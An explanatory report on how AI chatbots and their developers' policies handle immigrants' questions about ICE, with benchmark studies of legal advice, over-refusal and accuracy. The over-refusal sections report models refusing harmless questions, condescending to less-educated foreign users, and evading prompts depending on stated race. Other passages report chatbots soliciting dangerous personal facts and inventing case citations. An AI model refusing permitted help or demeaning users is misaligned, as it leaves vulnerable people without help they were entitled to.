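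Under the 2026 text, Claude should tell the man whose hearing is on Thursday plainly what will probably happen if he doesn't appear, and explain his lawful alternatives. Unlike in 2023, it should give this answer along with the advice to find a lawyer, who might spot a defense that he and Claude would both miss.

Anthropic has therefore relaxed what it asks of Claude while still requiring professional review from businesses that pass Claude's advice on. Oddly, this means someone using the Claude app might get more direct advice about her case than a client of a legal aid group whose chatbot runs on the same model. Anthropic could argue that people trust a legal aid group more and are more likely to act on what its chatbot tells them, but the app user may have nobody else to ask and may rely on the answer just as heavily.

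### OpenAI's Model Spec and safe completions

OpenAI has long told its models to consider what the user intends. The Model Spec of early 2025 had a section headed "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under that version, a model could tell a shop owner how thieves usually steal, but was supposed to refuse to tell someone who said he wanted to shoplift.

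That approach works badly for a man with a removal order who has nowhere to sleep. If he asks for a list of shelters, any chatbot will give him one. If he adds that ICE is looking for him, giving him the same list might count as helping with a crime, depending on whether he wants a place to sleep or a place to hide, and on which section of the law his order is based on. He could therefore get a worse answer by explaining his situation honestly.

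OpenAI's safe completions offer a partial way out. OpenAI researchers described the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which they published when the company launched GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide from the prompt whether to help fully or to refuse. With safe completions, the training judges the answer instead. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two:

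*r* = *h* × *s*

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer that is either unsafe or useless gets a total of zero, however high its other score. An answer can also score as helpful by offering a safe alternative to what the user asked for.

Here is how that might work for the man who asks where ICE can't find him. The numbers are invented.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
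|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests places to hide | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines to suggest hiding places, explains how to check whether the order is final and how to ask a court to pause removal, and helps him find a free lawyer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Training would push the model toward the last answer. The researchers reported that the method made models more helpful and safer than training on refusals did, especially on questions that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. The unsafe mistakes that models still made were less severe. Those results weren't about immigration, but requests to avoid immigration enforcement can also serve good or bad purposes.

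But the safety score depends on what the people who write the scoring rules consider unsafe. If they include any help in avoiding ICE, telling a woman that she may keep her door shut would score close to zero, and the model would learn to withhold that information. The same answer would score well if they included only help with crimes. OpenAI's usage policies don't specify which definition to use, so the method improves the form of an answer without resolving the disagreement over what help is unsafe.

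#### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. thezvi compared the spec with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. He noticed, however, that the rules neither businesses nor users can override now put more emphasis on preventing the model from "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws".

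The reference to applicable laws could greatly affect how a model handles requests about hiding and sheltering people. It could have little effect if it mainly concerns the model's own actions, such as sending a forged document, because explaining the harboring statute to a pastor doesn't violate any law.

Other parts of the revision favor fuller answers. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, without treating its guess about what he would eventually decide as his decision. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the different meanings. Both instructions apply when someone asks whether to skip "my appointment with immigration", which could be a court hearing or an ICE check-in. The model should explain the consequences of missing either.

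The revised text also covers how an assistant should handle private facts it happens to know. In one of OpenAI's examples, which thezvi criticizes as unrealistic, the model is ordering food from a restaurant and finds a peanut allergy in an old order confirmation from a different one. It should ask the user before passing that on. Immigration status is far more sensitive than an allergy, so a model that had read a removal order in someone's email should not mention it in a message to that person's landlord. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, under a new section on context, the model should use memory and personal information proportionately and respect the user's privacy and control.

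### Imagining everyone who might ask about raids

Anthropic's 2026 constitution has a different method for mixed cases. Claude usually can't check who is asking or why, and many people send it similar messages. Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that setting and ask which response would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would help them do little damage or would benefit other people so much.

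If a thousand people in one city asked "where near me have raids been reported?" on the same morning, their motives would be guesswork, because nobody has surveyed such people. Many would probably be undocumented and want to get to work without meeting agents. Some would be citizens or green card holders who fear a stop like Jason Gavidia's. The group would also include parents deciding who should collect the children, shop owners, reporters, and volunteers who film arrests. A handful may want to warn a relative whom officers are looking for, and one might want to attack agents.

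If Claude refused all of these requests, it would hardly slow down the attacker, who can read the local news or search social media, and everyone else would have to rely on rumor. At the other extreme, Claude could try to work out where agents are at this moment, which vehicles they drive and which hotel they are staying in. That would help the attacker a great deal but the parent hardly at all, because she only wants to know which streets to avoid.

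The best answer is a partial one in which Claude passes on recent public reports, with their times and sources, but leaves out anything that identifies particular agents or shows where they stay.

The exercise also shows when the answer should change. Almost everyone who asks which exit officers aren't watching wants to help someone escape a particular arrest. If the message adds that the user wants revenge on the agents, the people likely to send it are far more dangerous as a group, and Claude should refuse and be more careful for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic points out that thinking in terms of policies can also help when someone splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A user who asks where the agents are, then when their shift ends, and then where they park is making a quite different request from a parent who asks one question.

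A serious objection is that the result depends on what one counts as harm, which the exercise doesn't define. Someone who thinks that avoiding a lawful arrest is itself a serious harm would conclude that several hundred of the same thousand people intend harm. Anthropic's constitution lists the rule of law and legitimate authority, as well as privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, among the values Claude should weigh, but it doesn't rank them. A supporter of the enforcement campaign could therefore run the exercise in good faith and decide that Claude should refuse.

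Still, two features of this request count against refusing. The information is public, so Claude adds little to what people can find on their own. And taking another street to work is lawful, even for someone ICE wants to arrest. The objection is stronger for requests where Claude would add something new, such as an analysis of past raids that predicts where agents will go next.

### The rules applied to the eight requests

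In the table below, "stated" means that a developer's text explicitly mentions the conduct or requirement. "Inferred" means that the result rests on a general clause that a reasonable person might interpret differently. The column for Google, Meta and xAI uses the dated texts described above.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. May I refuse to open the door to ICE? | Inferred: answer. | Stated: a business may give general legal information without professional review. Inferred: Claude may advise the person directly. | Inferred: answer. |
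| 2. How do I prepare my family for my detention? | Inferred: help. A business that offers tailored legal documents needs a licensed professional. | Stated: a business that prepares legal documents needs a qualified reviewer. Inferred: Claude may help a parent directly. | Inferred: help. Meta's ban on unlicensed legal practice may limit businesses. |
| 3. Where near me have raids been reported? | Stated: no distributing private information about individuals. Inferred: give public reports. | Stated: no tracking of a person. Inferred: give public reports. | Stated by Google: no tracking people without consent. Inferred for all three: give public reports. |
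| 4. Should I skip my ICE check-in or court hearing? | Inferred: explain the consequences and the lawful alternatives. | Inferred: the same, with a frank warning about the likely result. | Inferred: the same. |
| 5. Where can I stay so that ICE cannot find me, given a removal order? | Inferred: decline to suggest hiding places, and explain the legal options. | Inferred: the same. | Inferred: the same, though the Grok 4.1 instructions leave more room where hiding isn't clearly a crime. |
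| 6. May our church house a family with a removal order? | Inferred: explain the law, but don't help conceal the family. | Inferred: the same. | Inferred: the same. |
| 7. How do I get false papers for a job? | Inferred from the bans on fraud and illicit goods: decline. | Stated: no creating or buying falsified documents. | Inferred from the bans on illegal activity: decline. |
| 8. How do we physically stop an arrest? | Stated: no violence. Inferred: decline to plan obstruction without violence if it would be a crime. | Stated: no violence or intimidation. Inferred: the same as OpenAI. | Stated by Meta: no furthering violence. Inferred for all three: decline to plan a crime. |

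Most of the table is inference, because the developers state a rule mainly where the conduct would be wrong whoever did it, as with forged documents and violence. On hiding and sheltering people, where immigration law is most complicated, a model has to work out whether a general clause applies. It often can't, because the answer depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned and may not know, such as the ground for a removal order. Safe completions are a sensible response, since the model can give the lawful part of the answer without deciding whether the conduct is a felony.

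The business that runs the chatbot can limit any of these responses. But under Anthropic's constitution, even a bank's chatbot that is only allowed to discuss accounts should at least tell the woman at the door that it can't help with this, so she can quickly look elsewhere. The constitution also tells Claude to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business has instructed.

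A model may also fail to follow its developer's rules. In October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was still looking for training methods that would make them do so, CNA reported.

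## Whether chatbots answer, refuse or send the user to a lawyer

Nobody seems to have published a test of current chatbots on questions like the eight requests. A limited search can miss a small audit, especially one by a local group or in Spanish. For now, there is no figure for how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini tells a woman that she may keep her door closed, or tells a man with a removal order only that it can't help.

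Journalists have mostly tested chatbots on the politics of immigration. Quartz reported that in a GPT-4-era test, Gemini was the only chatbot that wouldn't answer whether undocumented immigrants help the country's GDP. Gizmodo later asked several chatbots for chants in support of ICE. Vals AI's Immigration Bench, which Lind covered, measures the quality of legal answers.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. According to its full title, language models refuse to help users evade "unjust, absurd, and illegitimate rules". Its benchmark counts a rule as unjust only if the facts of the case show that it is, regardless of what the user claims, and no reasonable interpretation would justify the rule. One example is a rule requiring a nurse to report a sick child for deportation, which the benchmark treats as unjust even if a legislature passed it democratically.

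The benchmark's results would be hard to apply to someone hiding from ICE. It deliberately includes extreme evasion, such as trespass and signal jamming, because those make models refuse. According to the paper, "If the evasion were mild, there would be nothing to measure". A model's refusal to help the nurse jam a signal is little evidence of whether it would explain what a warrant looks like. Many people also don't consider removal orders unjust, so they would see a refusal to help someone hide from one as correct.

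### What UPLBench asked

The best evidence on how chatbots handle immigration questions comes from a test about legal services, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, UPLBench, is built from 65 court cases on the unauthorized practice of law, which means doing a lawyer's work without a license. State rules differ, but nonlawyers may generally give legal information, not legal advice. Some immigrants have lost their chance at legal residency because of unlicensed advisers, and others have been deported.

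The benchmark's cases come from 33 state and federal courts and cover immigration, bankruptcy, foreclosure, family law and personal injury. For each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the victim's problem and three requests for help that the court had said only lawyers could give. In an Ohio foreclosure case, a homeowner asks the chatbot which documents to file, then asks it to write them, then asks what other legal authorities to cite. Laying out the usual options counts as information, while telling the homeowner which document to file counts as advice. The benchmark mostly covers filings and legal services rather than escaping arrest.

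The researchers sent the requests to 23 models. Six were the default free model and the top paid model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 17 were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the oldest from 2023. The researchers ran each three-turn conversation three times with the user's state and three times without it, producing 26,910 replies.

An AI model then judged whether each reply gave legal advice, and the researchers also recorded whether it referred the user to a lawyer or another outside source of help. A reply can do both. Suppose a man asks what to do because a judge ordered him removed after he missed a hearing. UPLBench would probably classify these invented replies as follows:

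| Reply | Legal advice | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to help, in one sentence | No | None |
| Explains in general how people ask a court to reopen such an order, and tells him he should contact a legal aid group | No | Firm |
| Tells him to file a motion because the notice went to his old address, and writes it for him | Yes | None |
| Writes the same motion, and tells him he should have a lawyer check it | Yes | Firm |

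Because a flat refusal and a general explanation both count as "no advice", the benchmark doesn't provide a refusal rate.

### How often the models advised and referred

The models gave legal advice in 58.4% of all replies and in 52% of those about immigration, the lowest share of the five fields. They referred the user elsewhere in 81.0% of all replies, or in 61.5% if only firm referrals count, such as "you should contact an attorney". Because 58.4% and 81.0% add up to 139.4%, at least 39.4% of replies must have included both advice and a referral.

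At most 48% of the immigration replies were refusals. The share was lower if any of the replies without advice were general explanations.

These averages cover models that behaved very differently. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave legal advice in 20.3% of its replies and DeepSeek R1 in 88.5%. OpenAI's models averaged 76.1%. One of them, chat-latest, had the lowest referral rate of any model, at 38.8%, and was one of the two models used to represent the ChatGPT app. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a removal order may therefore be more likely to get advice, and less likely to hear about a lawyer, than the averages suggest.

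Newer models gave more legal advice and fewer referrals, but the fall in referrals could be due to chance. When the researchers randomly shuffled the models' release dates, a rise in advice at least as steep as the observed one appeared less than 1% of the time. A fall in referrals at least as steep as the observed one appeared about 8% of the time (p = 0.077).

The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers labeled 102 replies by hand, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The labeling model's agreement with each of them was about 0.6. The labels are reliable enough to show large differences between models, but not differences of a point or two.

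#### Two Claude models compared

Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it more often in 60 of the 65 cases. Escher and colleagues connect this to Anthropic dropping its old principle against specific legal advice. The timing fits, since Anthropic published the new text between the two releases. But Haiku was the free default and Fable the top paid model, and the researchers acknowledge that the two probably differ in other ways, such as size. Comparing two similar models from before and after the change would be more convincing.

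Whatever the cause, people who couldn't pay for Claude got fewer direct answers about their own cases. Those who think the advice is dangerous will see this as protection, but someone with no lawyer and a hearing within days may see it as worse service.

#### Where the user lives and what they have already asked

When users named their state, 21 of the 23 models gave more legal advice, with a median rise of 4.4 points. The researchers suggest that models are more willing to advise someone who discloses more. The models may also have had enough information to give specific advice. Location can matter even in immigration cases, as it does for bond.

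Referrals to lawyers fell by a median of 12.6 points between the first and second replies, and 22 of the 23 models showed a drop. The researchers conclude that chatbots are less likely to mention a lawyer as a conversation goes on. That may be true, but the drop could also occur because the follow-up requests differ from the opening one. In the Ohio case, the second request is for a draft rather than an explanation. A model may also leave out the referral because it has just given one. Researchers could ask for a draft in the first message to separate these explanations.

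In a long conversation about ICE, a second referral to a lawyer could matter more than the first. A man might ask a general question about removal orders, get a referral, and only mention several messages later that ICE deported him once before. That earlier deportation could expose him to a felony charge.

### A letter to an immigration judge

One of the paper's samples shows that this help can be both useful and risky. The user is a Mexican father of three US citizen children who has lived in the United States for more than twelve years. OpenAI's chat-latest drafted a polite letter for him to an immigration judge in Cleveland and offered a Spanish version. It also asked how old the children were, whether he supported them, whether any had medical problems, and whether they would have to go to Mexico with him.

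Those questions are sensible, because someone who has lived in the country for ten years may be able to apply for cancellation of removal if deportation would cause exceptional hardship to a citizen child. But the printed part of the letter doesn't mention that application or any other. It also states that he is a citizen of Mexico and gives the month he entered. If he hasn't already admitted those facts in court, the letter could give the government evidence it needs to deport him. A lawyer would check what he had admitted before sending anything.

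UPLBench classifies the letter as unauthorized practice of law because the chatbot tailored it to his situation. The paper contrasts the letter with a reply from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which reads in full, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The benchmark counts this refusal as the correct response.

### Whether legal advice is the right thing to count

Escher and colleagues count any legal advice from a chatbot as a violation, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero. Telling a woman with officers at her door that she doesn't have to let them in would probably count against the chatbot, even though the answer is sound.

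They defend the standard by arguing that the law protects a lawyer's client in ways it doesn't protect a chatbot's user. A lawyer has to be competent, loyal and discreet, and a client can sue for malpractice or complain to the bar. Someone who loses an immigration case after bad advice from a nonlawyer has fewer remedies, and a missed deadline may be impossible to fix. These are good reasons to worry about who gives the advice, but they don't show that a refusal leaves the person better off, because the study didn't compare chatbot users with people who had no help.

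The licensing rules also protect lawyers from competition. The paper cites earlier research finding that lawyers make more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year.

Whether a chatbot can practice law is unsettled. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" who could practice law. If OpenAI loses, developers could have a strong reason to make their models decline legal requests again, including requests from immigrants.

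### What the attorneys criticized

Four attorneys also reviewed samples of the conversations. One practiced immigration law and read ten transcripts, covering five models' answers to each of two court cases.

The immigration attorney objected to chatbots that suggested specific forms for a change of immigration status. Their lists of documents were too short for a complete application, so the government might reject it or, worse, accept it and then deny it. In their introduction, Escher and colleagues write that the chatbots' muddled options included missteps that make migrants "more visible to officials seeking to deport them". They don't quote the attorney on this point or explain how it would happen. One likely way is through the application itself, which gives officials the person's name, address and history even if they deny it.

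The attorney also criticized chat-latest for asking for sensitive information: when the user's permission to stay expired, whether they had overstayed, and whether they had an arrest or removal history. Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover what a person tells a chatbot, and the attorney thought a chatbot shouldn't offer to fill out the form without clear protections for that information. The researchers then searched the other transcripts and found that six more models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had directly asked whether the user or a relative had been deported before.

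Yet the attorneys across all the fields also complained that chatbots didn't ask for enough facts. In immigration cases, the facts a lawyer most needs are often the most dangerous to the client if the wrong people learn them. A chatbot can avoid part of this problem by explaining which facts would change the answer without asking the user to reveal them. For example, it could say that a past deportation makes applying much riskier and that anyone who has been deported should see a lawyer before filing anything.

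The reviewers also found accurate descriptions of the law inadequate when they left out how dangerous legal procedures have become. The man who asks whether to skip his ICE check-in needs to hear both that he is required to attend and that there is a real chance he will be arrested there. A chatbot that dwells on the arrests might frighten him into staying home.

The attorneys approved when chatbots encouraged people to seek help and listed resources. But the immigration attorney worried that bad advice would discourage users from pursuing relief they could get, and the group feared that a chatbot that readily drafted documents would keep people from talking to a lawyer.

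The advocacy group Georgia Appleseed had similar complaints about chatbots' advice on school problems. Its *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* found that no model consistently told parents to call a lawyer. One drafted a letter that could have ruined the family's relationship with the school, without asking what the parent and the school had already done.

Ten transcripts and one immigration attorney can show kinds of mistakes but not how common they are. Some of the conversations came from old models, including a small 2023 DeepSeek model that made several of the errors. The attorneys read about the original court case first and saw the researchers' labels next to each transcript, which may have made them look harder for harm than in a blind review.

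### When refusing is the mistake

Other researchers study the opposite error. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as a model's failure to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples, taken from OpenAI, is a shop owner's question about shoplifting. A woman's question about whether ICE can enter with an administrative warrant would be an equally good example, because a helpful answer need not involve any crime.

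According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in 10 categories, and an earlier benchmark, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that its researchers wrote by hand. Neither has a category for immigration. Some of OR-Bench's prompts may well mention it, but the overall results wouldn't show how models treat people who ask about ICE.

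XSTest identifies a cause of needless refusals that could affect questions about immigration enforcement. Models often react to particular words, so they may refuse a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer program because it resembles one about killing a person. Immigration questions often contain words like "illegal", "hide" and "fake". If a worker asked what to do because her employer had given her fake papers without telling her, a model that reacted to the phrase "fake papers" would refuse to help someone who may be a victim.

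People sometimes try to prevent such refusals by explaining that they have a professional reason to ask, but this may not work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a later version of the same paper, tested small models that an organization can run on its own computers and found that they refused more often when prompts claimed legal authority. Its researchers believe this is the first systematic study of over-refusal in the legal and judicial field. The study concerns criminal law, but a legal aid group that runs such a model to protect clients' privacy should still check whether telling the model that its users are lawyers makes the answers worse.

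The data researchers use to judge answers can label an unnecessary refusal as correct. RewardBench is a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a RewardBench item in which a user asks for help with a legal notice to a neighbor about their shared fence. The reply labeled correct refuses and tells the user to consult a lawyer. The reply labeled wrong provides a template, explains that the chatbot isn't a lawyer, and recommends seeing one. The paper calls this a mislabel, which seems right, at least for a letter about a fence.

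But UPLBench might well classify the template as unauthorized practice of law. The same reply can fail on one benchmark and pass on another, so a developer who wants to improve a model's legal answers has to decide which benchmark to use. The template is the better answer to a question about a fence, but the case for having a lawyer write an application to stay in the country is much stronger, because a mistake can lead to deportation.

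### Whether the user's background changes the answer

People who ask about ICE often have to reveal where they come from, and some write in limited English. Several studies have tested whether such details make models refuse, but none used questions about immigration enforcement.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated foreigner who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% with no biography. It sometimes told the user that a question seemed beyond their life experience, though it answered the same question correctly for other users.

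When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending, patronizing or mocking 43.74% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. It sometimes imitated broken English when refusing less educated users. Claude also avoided subjects such as nuclear power, weapons, drugs and female health when the user was less educated and from Iran or Russia.

The other two models in the study didn't refuse these users more often. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of their questions, compared with 0.19% without a biography, and Llama 3 refused 1.83%, compared with 1.95%. MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Study*, a news account of the work, says that "the models" refused vulnerable users at higher rates, but the paper's figures don't show this for GPT-4 or Llama 3.

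All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for users with less education or limited English. Country of origin made much less difference for highly educated users.

The researchers presented the study at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since tried to reduce needless refusals. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers admit that these may be caricatures. A real user is more likely to reveal limited English by making mistakes than by saying that she comes from a small village. The study can't show that current models have the same problem, but it is a good reason to test them for it.

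#### Stating an identity and sounding like it

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stating a user's identity with signaling it through dialect. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others didn't state an identity but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the English spoken informally in Singapore.

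Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. A stated Singaporean identity lowered the refusal rate by 1.8 points, so being foreign didn't always make refusal more likely. There were almost no refusals when users wrote in dialect instead of stating an identity, and Qwen never refused in either case.

Of the 1,743 responses the study counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest, about 98%, were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute the evasions to guardrails that react to the user's stated identity. But a request for the full prompt may just mean that the model failed to identify the task, and putting a biography before a half-finished sentence could make that more likely. That wouldn't explain why the evasions varied with the user's race, which remains a concern.

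A test of immigration questions could easily miss evasive replies. If someone asks whether he should go to his hearing and the chatbot only explains how immigration courts work, it has neither refused nor answered the question. Researchers would need to read the replies, or at least a good sample of them, instead of just searching for phrases like "I can't help".

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows why researchers should test more than one model. It audited refusals on prompts about nationality and confirmed refusals only from Llama 3.1, with none from the other models tested, including Gemma 3 and Mistral. An average across the models would have made refusal look like a general tendency.

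There is even less evidence on Spanish. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that journalists and researchers asked five models the same 25 election questions in English and Spanish, and found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. The test measured accuracy rather than refusals, and the models are now old.

None of these studies used prompts that identified the user as undocumented, which is the detail most likely to matter here. Researchers could easily test its effect by asking models, in English and Spanish, whether someone has to open the door to ICE, with and without the sentence "I have no papers." The right to keep the door closed is the same either way, so a refusal that appeared only when that sentence was included would be hard to defend.

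## The risks to users from wrong answers and exposed information

A chatbot can harm people by getting immigration law wrong. It can also harm them by keeping a record of their questions, since someone asking how to avoid ICE may well mention in the same message that they are undocumented.

### How accurate chatbots are on immigration law

The most useful test of accuracy is *Immigration Bench* (2026), which the testing company Vals AI built with the Talent Mobility Fund, a philanthropic program. Experts wrote 262 questions for seven types of user, including international students, employers and university advisors. Each model talks with a simulated user over several turns, so it can ask for facts before it advises. Its score on a question is the share of the points on an expert's list that it covers.

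On October 28, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the 25 models with an average of 75.4%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.1% and GPT-6 Astra 67.7%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite came last with 55.7%. But Fable covered every point on only 26.3% of the questions, or about 69 of the 262.

The other 193 answers may have been incomplete rather than false. In a similar Vals AI test about household finances, about 95% of the failed points were advice that the model left out or gave only in part. An omission can still be disastrous. If a man says he missed court, a chatbot could correctly explain how people reopen a case without mentioning that he may have only 180 days to do it.

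People who use free chatbots may also get worse answers than the top-scoring models give. In the finance test, the default models in ChatGPT and Google's free products ranked 25th to 28th out of 28.

Every model was better at explaining immigration rules than at applying them to the person asking. Vals AI concludes that no model is good enough to trust with immigration guidance. Whether someone should avoid chatbots for this depends on where else they would get help.

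#### Rules from 2025 and 2026

The models did worst on recent law. They covered 7.3% of the points about rules from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64.0% for established law. Even the best model with web search covered 43.1% of the recent points. Since the overall scores are close to the figure for established law, recent rules can make up only a small part of the test. Recent rules would make up much more of a conversation about bond or arrests at court, so the overall scores probably overstate how well the models would answer people trying to avoid ICE.

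Lind reported that even models with web search supplied less than a third of what the experts wanted on recent rules. That seems to contradict the 43.1%, but both can be right if she meant typical models and Vals AI meant the best one. She may also have been thinking of Vals AI's finding that all 25 models combined covered about 29% of the recent points. That figure can't include the runs with web search, because a combined score can't be lower than its best model's score. The 43.1% is the better guide to what a single model with search can do, though it is the top result.

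The persona for people with fragile or temporary status was one of the two lowest-scoring for every model. It includes people with Temporary Protected Status, which shields nationals of some countries in crisis, and people in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program for those brought to the country as children. The best model covered only 63.9% of the points for these users. Web search raised the average score on employers' questions by 10.4 points, compared with 6.0 points or less for any other persona.

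The scores are better evidence about models' answers on visas and work permits than about their answers on hiding from a removal order. They show how accurate models are on the law around the eight requests, but not how a model would respond to someone who made one of them.

### How a wrong answer can lead to arrest or a lost claim

Suppose a man who crossed the border without inspection fifteen years ago asks what would happen if ICE stopped him on a long drive. An assistant trained on the law as it stood in 2024 might tell him that a judge could release him on bond within weeks. He might then make the drive without arranging care for his children. Under the policy DHS adopted in July 2025, ICE could hold him for months without a bond hearing.

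Chatbots could mislead DACA recipients in a similar way. Recipients must renew their work permits every two years, and CNN's *DACA recipients are losing protections and work permits as renewal delays surge* describes a man who applied in December 2025 and was still waiting. Todd Schulte, who runs the advocacy group FWD.us, told CNN that processing times had risen by 400% to 1000%, basing his estimate on conversations with employers and recipients. A chatbot that relied on older processing times might tell someone to apply too late.

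Someone whose DACA status lapses could be arrested, and even current recipients are less safe than they were. *Attacks on DACA Continue, Renewal Delays Drag on*, from the employers' group ABIC, says that ICE arrested at least 261 DACA recipients between January and November 2025 and that 86 were removed. *Trump Has Quietly Dismantled Protections for Dreamers*, from the think tank Third Way, argues that the administration has made recipients easier to arrest without formally ending the program. "DACA protects you from deportation" is therefore risky advice for someone deciding whether to travel.

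Web search can't fully solve this, because many of the changes never appeared in a new law or regulation. *Under the Radar II*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat who opposes these policies, describes how the administration has changed the system through internal memos, new readings of old rules and deliberate slowdowns. A search in the summer of 2025 would not have found ICE's memo on entering homes, which stayed secret for eight months. Search also brings in bad sources. Lind warns that many websites now consist of AI-generated answers to common questions. An assistant should at least look for recent changes before it answers, and give the date of the rule it relies on.

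#### Advice that is right for a different warrant

Some answers are wrong for reasons unrelated to recent changes. Pham and Garcia (2025), in *AI for Good*, imagine an app that answers "What should I do if ICE comes to my house?" Their suggested advice includes having the person named in the warrant step outside and close the door to protect the rest of the household.

Telling a man to go outside to immigration officers may be sensible if a judge has signed a warrant for his arrest, because the officers can probably come in for him anyway. If they have only an ICE warrant, he would be walking out to be arrested by officers who may have had no right to enter. An AI assistant would need to find out who signed the warrant before giving this advice.

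#### Deadlines, translations and invented cases

A user can lose a claim because he didn't know which fact to mention. Lind gives the example of asylum, which the government generally denies to people who apply more than a year after arriving. Someone who has been in the country for eleven months and asks how asylum works needs to hear about that deadline first. If he applies two months later, he may lose a strong claim unless he qualifies for an exception. A chatbot can't determine that his deadline is close unless he says when he arrived, but it can mention the deadline to everyone who asks about asylum.

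*The Automation of Deportation?* (Browning, 2025) also discusses invented citations and mistranslation as risks of using generative AI in immigration cases. The best-known example of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the decisions, they used ChatGPT to produce those too, and the court sanctioned them. Pham and Garcia note that judges have often been more lenient with people who represent themselves, but leniency won't help someone whose only legal argument rests on an invented case.

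Translation errors can do more damage in asylum cases than in most others, because judges treat inconsistencies as a sign of lying. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's written statement. The statement no longer matched what she had said in her interviews, and a court denied her claim. Anyone who uses a chatbot to translate a statement should have a person who speaks both languages check it before it goes to a court.

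### Lawyers, legal aid and frauds

A good lawyer is better than any chatbot, but many people don't have one. Pham and Garcia cite a 2016 study by Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer, which found that only 37% of people in removal proceedings, and 14% of those in detention, had a lawyer. The study covered cases from 2007 to 2012, and detention and the court backlog have both grown greatly since, so these percentages may be quite different now.

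Among people outside detention who applied for relief, 63% of those with a lawyer won it, compared with 13% of those without. In detention, the figures were 49% and 23%. Pham and Garcia present these as shares of everyone in each group, but the original study counted only applicants, and few people without a lawyer applied. Some of the difference must also come from lawyers choosing strong cases. Still, the small number of applications suggests that a chatbot could help by telling people that a form of relief exists and that they should ask a lawyer about it before their hearing.

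Legal aid groups offer this help for free, but people have to find the right one and get an appointment in time. Chatbots aren't very good at directing them there. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports on a Vals AI test covering civil legal problems in general, in which 23 models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services. "Contact an immigration attorney" is little use to someone who doesn't know one, so the assistant should look up a nearby group and give its phone number, languages and fees.

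AI may also help by letting legal aid lawyers take on more cases. In a field study by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim, which Pham and Garcia cite, 90% of the lawyers who tried AI tools became more productive by their own estimate. When lawyers use AI this way, they still check its work.

#### Tools built for immigrants

Pham and Garcia want legal aid groups to offer their own apps, which would explain people's rights, prepare them for interviews or collect their information before they meet a lawyer. The apps would give information rather than legal advice. They could work in many languages over WhatsApp, and a group can update an app faster than it can reprint a leaflet.

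Someone still has to update an app's answers. Their essay, from the summer of 2025, gives the traditional rule on administrative warrants. By January 2026, an app with that answer would have needed a warning about the ICE memo.

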